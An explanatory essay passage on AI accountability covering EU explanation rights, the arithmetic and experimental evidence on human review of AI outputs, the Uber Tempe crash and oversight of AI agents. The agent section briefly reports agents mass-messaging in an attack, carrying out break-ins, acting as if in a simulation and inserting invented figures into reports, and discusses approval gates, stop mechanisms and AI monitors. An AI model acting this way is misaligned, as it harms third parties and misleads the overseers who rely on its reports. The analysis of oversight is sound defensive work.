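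The trial also tested radiologists working with one AI system in one country, so it is not evidence that the system would work alone or equally well elsewhere. Epic's first sepsis model shows how much accuracy can vary between hospitals. Unlike aspirin, an AI system can be changed after a trial, and the developer may then need to test it again.

London's argument is harder to extend to loans and prison sentences because, unlike cancer diagnoses, they can't be checked fairly soon. A woman whose X-ray looks suspicious has further tests, and a biopsy usually shows whether she has cancer, whatever the AI's reasons were. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could find out by approving some of them at random and accepting the losses, but a court could hardly release prisoners at random. Chesterman adds that patients hear about the risks of a treatment and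 make the important decisions themselves. Loomis had no such choice. When errors are hard to measure and people cannot refuse a decision, knowing the reasons for it is one of the few ways they can challenge it.

Rudin and London differ mainly on how often there is a real gap in accuracy between black boxes and readable models. If a readable model is as accurate as a black box, London has little reason to prefer the black box, and if the black box is much more accurate, Rudin's main rule would allow it. Researchers can find out how often such a gap exists only by building both kinds of model for the same task.

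### When explanation replaces openness

Busuioc and colleagues worry that explanation is replacing transparency. Their concern applies to both the GDPR and the AI Act, because under both the organisation under scrutiny writes the explanation. Software such as LIME makes this worse because it uses a simpler model to imitate the black box, and the imitation may weight the inputs differently from the original or even use different inputs.

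Public bodies, like the people they decide about, can lack information about the algorithms they use. Busuioc and colleagues cite the Netherlands Court of Auditors, which found that ministries knew little about algorithms whose development and management they had outsourced. One minister could give no information about an algorithm's quality and referred the auditors to the supplier. Under Article 86, a deployer like this would have to explain decisions it does not understand, probably by passing on what the supplier said.

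They propose that public authorities refuse to buy a high-risk system unless the supplier waives its claim to secrecy. Where a waiver is impossible, an authority should seriously consider not using such a system for important decisions. Suppliers that wanted government contracts would then have a reason to build systems they could open to inspection. This would have less effect on private lenders and employers, which have no comparable duty to the public.

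When Busuioc and colleagues wrote in 2022, the draft AI Act gave affected people no right to information and no way to complain to the authorities. Lawmakers have since added both. But Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer without access to the documents or data needed to check it, which is very close to the outcome Busuioc and colleagues warned against.

Openness cannot fully replace explanations of individual decisions, though. If the lender in the example published its formula and its approval rates by postcode, a journalist could find the hidden penalty, which no single refusal letter would reveal. But an applicant with a payment wrongly recorded against them would need an explanation of their own case, because neither publication would show the mistake.

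An authority with access to the lender's model could make such explanations much more trustworthy. It could take a few hundred refusal letters, re-enter each applicant's details with the change the letter mentions, and see whether the model now approves. It would not need to understand the model to do this. However, a letter that says "earn €80,000" would pass the test, because the model would approve the applicant at that income. To find the hidden penalty, the authority would also have to change details that the letters leave out, such as the postcode.

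## Human intervention and when it works

An applicant who learns why a system refused them a loan may still need a person who can change the decision, and lawmakers often rely on there being one. According to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), keeping a "human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard when American public bodies use AI. European law specifies in more detail what that person must be able to do.

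### What the law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. It must then offer safeguards, including at least the person's right to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the decision.

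The word "solely" might let a company avoid the rule by having an employee confirm every output and then saying that a person had decided. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union, makes this harder. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the decisions.

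The judges held that SCHUFA's calculation of the score was itself an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful in the EU unless an exception applies.

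The ruling doesn't specify how often a lender must depart from a score before the lender no longer counts as drawing strongly on it. Counting departures would be a poor test, since employees who overruled scores at random would pass it. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has since replaced Article 22 with new provisions, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

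Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems even when a person makes the final decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities can be exempt. These duties, like the others for high-risk systems, start in December 2027 at the earliest.

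Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but not that they resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal implications of naming this psychological tendency in a statute. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time for each case or a share of errors that overseers must catch.

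Many oversight policies are less specific. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) reviews 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some ask for "meaningful" human input.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can correct a mistake only if they have information that reveals it. Dutch officials lacked this information when they could not see why the childcare benefits model had flagged a family. The reviewer also needs the competence to recognise the mistake, enough time to look for it before the decision takes effect, and the authority to overrule the system without being punished. UnitedHealth's clinical staff may have had formal authority to overrule nH Predict, but a target of staying within 1% of its predictions would have made that authority risky to use.

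A shortfall in one of these conditions limits what the others can achieve. Suppose reviewers have time to examine 60% of cases properly, recognise 70% of the errors in those cases, and are willing to overrule the system on 70% of the errors they recognise. They would correct 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 30%, of all errors. Better training might raise the recognition rate to 90%, but they would still correct only about 38%.

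### When review adds errors

Reviewers also overturn some outputs that were correct. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Human review can add more errors than it removes. For example, a system that errs in 5% of 1,000 decisions makes 50 errors. Reviewers who correct 30% of those errors fix 15, but if they also overturn 4% of the 950 correct decisions, they introduce 38 new ones. The total rises from 50 to 73, even though each reviewer can point to real mistakes they caught.

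The inequality is harder to satisfy for an accurate system, because reviewers see many more correct outputs for every error:

| System's error rate | *c* must be more than | Highest *f* at which review helps, if *c* is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 × *f* | 0.3% |
| 5% | 19 × *f* | 1.6% |
| 20% | 4 × *f* | 7.5% |
| 40% | 1.5 × *f* | 20% |

This counts every error equally, which is often wrong. Cutting off a family's benefits by mistake can do far more harm than overpaying them. In the example, the reviewers introduce about 2.5 errors for each one they fix, so their work is still worthwhile if the errors they fix are more than 2.5 times as harmful as those they introduce.

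An organisation can also send reviewers only the uncertain cases. Suppose the system marks 100 of the 1,000 decisions as uncertain, and these include half of its 50 errors. The same reviewers would, on average, fix 7.5 of these 25 errors and overturn 3 of the 75 correct outputs, so total errors would fall from 50 to 45.5. Nobody would review the other 25 errors, because the system did not mark those decisions as uncertain.

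### Experiments on people and AI together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

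The results are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (0.64), but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). So adding AI usually helped the people, but in many cases the AI alone or the people alone would have been more accurate.

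The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). One research team's experiments show the contrast well, because the AI happened to be equally accurate on two different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
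|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the inequality, the bird experts' *c* was high enough relative to their *f*, while the people reading hotel reviews, who were barely better than guessing, overturned too many correct answers. Accuracy is therefore a weak argument for human review of a system that outperforms its reviewers. These experiments mostly predate today's language models, and the overall loss came from tasks where people chose among fixed options. On tasks such as writing, people and AI together seemed to do slightly better than either alone, though this could be chance.

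People who are good at a task can also follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. On those 12, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%.

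The researchers invented the suggestions, so the experiment does not measure how a real product performs. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists working with a real system found more cancers. Both results can be true, because good advice can improve overall results even if doctors rarely catch the bad advice.

Training may not be enough to prevent this. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions shown to one group, and that group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse than the other group's. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the training reduced the effect.

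The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people who checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. A deployer can easily create the first problem by letting staff accept an output with one click but requiring a written justification to reject it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that the evidence on whether time pressure also contributes is mixed.

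### When explanations help reviewers

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence. Opposite effects may cancel out in the average. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations made people rely too much on AI, but reduced this overreliance when checking the output was easier than doing the task unaided.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Only the step-by-step reasoning clearly helped, raising accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. The ranked list misled radiologists most. When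 its first suggestion was wrong, they adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors find errors. Their figures support this only weakly, because radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30%) as with a bare diagnosis (25% to 31%). GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75%). In cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, so better advice probably accounts for some of the improvement.

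*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent success. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, a court can rule for the company without a hearing. At the participating Los Angeles court, only 6% of defendants in debt cases respond, so court staff are often the only people who check the company's claim. They have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases that the court had decided for the company. They found that the court should have rejected 4% and reduced the amount in 10%, and that 32% needed corrections before a ruling.

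The team built an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each requirement and links every recommendation to a highlighted passage in the case file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time on each requirement. They also made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance of the debt. They followed some wrong recommendations where students working alone had been right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

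The citations worked largely because finding a date in 55 pages is slow, while checking a highlighted one takes seconds. They gave the students evidence from outside the model, though they did not explain how the model reached its recommendation. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, far more than the court's staff. Citations are less useful when the assistant overlooks something, because it then has no passage to highlight.

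Another way to reduce over-reliance is to have people make up their own minds first, as *Trusting the Tool* notes, though this gives up much of the time the system saves. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested something similar on 122 questions where an AI model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Showing people the model's top two answers made them much more accurate on the 46 but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the 76. The study did not find this imbalance when people instead answered parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. An organisation that sends doubtful cases to reviewers should therefore consider withholding the system's answer.

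Experiments lasting a few hours may not predict what people do over years. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky judges, who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool but then drifted back to their old habits. A deployer that measures *c* and *f* only once, when it introduces a system, may soon have outdated figures.

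### The Uber test car in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records:

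| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier movements each time |
| 1.2 | It recognised that a collision was imminent but held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the wheel |

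The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake suddenly. Whenever its own system was driving, Uber also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

At 43 miles an hour, or about 19 metres a second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs roughly 55 metres to stop, which means almost three seconds' warning. When the alert sounded, the car was less than four metres from Herzberg. Vasquez could not see that the software had been changing its classification of Herzberg for several seconds, so she could have prevented the crash only by watching the road constantly and spotting Herzberg herself.

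Video showed Vasquez looking down for much of the journey. Her phone was streaming a television show, though her defence was that she was only listening to it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and gave her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly, and for doing too little about complacency. Months before the crash, the company had cut the staff in each car from two to one, and its managers rarely checked the video of drivers at work.

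In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged, and a grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame despite having had little control over it. She compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to absorb the force, except that the person protects the technology and the company behind it rather than a driver. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, people blamed the operators for failures in which confusing automated systems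 had played a large part.

The Uber case partly fits this. Vasquez wasn't simply a scapegoat, because she had the authority to brake and would have had time if she had been watching. But Uber had asked her to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours in case it failed, a task people are known to do badly. Uber also decided how the software would classify people, whether it would warn her, and whether she would have a colleague beside her. She received the only criminal conviction, although Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within days of the crash.

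*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. Vasquez could influence whether the car hit Herzberg, but had little understanding of how its software would fail. By this standard, responsibility for the system's design belongs with the people at Uber who knew about the braking delay and could have changed it.

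Elish's argument also applies to Article 14. If a hospital appoints a nurse to oversee an AI system and gives her too little time to do it, the law's requirement for a human overseer makes her the obvious person to blame. The five conditions therefore protect reviewers as well as affected persons.

### Agents that act faster than people can check

The systems discussed so far produce an output that a person can accept or reject, or at least have a person watching them. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the usual models of oversight were designed for systems like these, which classify something and pass the result to a person. An AI agent may carry out hundreds of steps with nobody watching, and in 2026 developers often noticed too late what their agents had done. There are three main ways to keep some control over agents, each with a different drawback.

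One option is to require a person's approval before an agent takes consequential actions. A person can't approve every action. The agents involved in the Hugging Face attack sent more than 70,000 messages and files in six days, and at 30 seconds each, one person would have needed over 580 hours just to read them. The developer therefore has to decide in advance which actions count as consequential, such as spending money, deleting files, contacting an outside system or changing the agent's own monitoring. Ordinary software should then block these actions until someone approves them, because an agent that believes it is in a simulation may not realize its actions have consequences. The person approving an action should see the actual command as well as the agent's description of it.

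Approval takes time and attention. If only one request in 200 is harmful, people see 199 harmless ones for each harmful one and may start approving by habit. The earlier inequality would then require *c* to be more than 199 times *f*. But the two errors here usually do very unequal harm. Wrongly blocking a harmless act may waste a few minutes, while wrongly allowing a harmful one could lead to a break-in, so approval can be worthwhile even when people block many harmless acts.

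Another option is to let agents run and give someone the power to stop them. This interrupts less work, but it only works if someone notices the problem before the harm is done. Having that power was not enough in June, when OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the agents and let the test continue. Stopping an agent can also cause harm. An agent halted while moving a database might leave it unusable, which is why Article 14 asks for a halt "in a safe state". An automatic stop would be faster than a person, but the more sensitive it is, the more often it interrupts harmless work. Uber faced the same trade-off when it chose to delay braking.

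People can also review samples of what agents did. This takes little work and doesn't slow anything down, but it finds problems only after they happen and often misses rare ones. If one run in 10,000 contains a break-in, a random sample of 1,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, reviewers would need to examine about 30,000 runs. Sampling works much better for common faults, such as an agent that adds invented figures to its reports in 5% of runs.

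Developers therefore use AI monitors to choose what people should look at. A monitor can read everything, but Anthropic's second search covered 481 million transcripts, and at that scale even a false alarm rate of 0.01% would produce about 48,000 false alerts. Monitors may also accept information too readily. *Trusting the Tool* applies the psychology of automation bias to language models that look for security weaknesses, and examines whether they rely too much on another tool's assurance that code is safe.

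### Proving that oversight works

Green argues that requiring human oversight can make a government's algorithm seem safe when it isn't, and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm it causes. He would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification democratically before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

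An agency could collect some of that evidence fairly cheaply by slipping 100 cases with known errors into reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they correct. If they corrected 30, the agency would estimate *c* at 30%, give or take about 9 percentage points. It could estimate *f* using cases known to be correct. The test would be harder to run for parole or credit, where nobody may ever know the right answer. Reviewers who expected planted errors might also be more careful than usual. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with a requirement like Article 14's. It would be far harder for a developer to show that someone would press a stop button in time than to show that the button exists.

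Keeping a person responsible may also be justified even if they add nothing to accuracy. The legal and computing scholar Reuben Binns argues that individual justice means judging each case on its own merits. An algorithm applies patterns from earlier cases, so it may be unable to account for a circumstance that its designers never included. A benefits officer can listen to a claimant explain that a payment was late because of a funeral and decide that the rule should not apply. Such exceptions might be too few in 1,000 cases to noticeably change the error rate. People affected by a decision may also reasonably want to put their case to someone who can understand it and must answer for the result.

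This is a good argument for letting people appeal to someone with real power to change the decision, but a much weaker one for having an employee review every output at four minutes per case. That employee cannot judge the merits of an individual case either, and Green is right that their presence may reassure the public more than it should.

Green's proposal has a drawback that he would need to weigh in each case. While an agency gathers evidence and seeks approval, it keeps using its existing process, which may be worse than the new one. The Los Angeles court's unaided reviewers were already letting through cases they should have rejected, and a long approval process would delay a tool that might help them. The proposal also covers only governments. Banks, hospitals and AI developers don't answer to the public in the same way, so a regulator would have to examine their evidence instead.

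The two positions conflict less if responsibility doesn't have to fall on the reviewer. A law could bar deployers from counting human review as a safeguard until they have measured how well it works, and also require a named senior manager to answer for the system from the first day. That manager, unlike the reviewer, can change the workload, the targets and the software. At Uber, the manager would have been someone who could put a second person back in the car.
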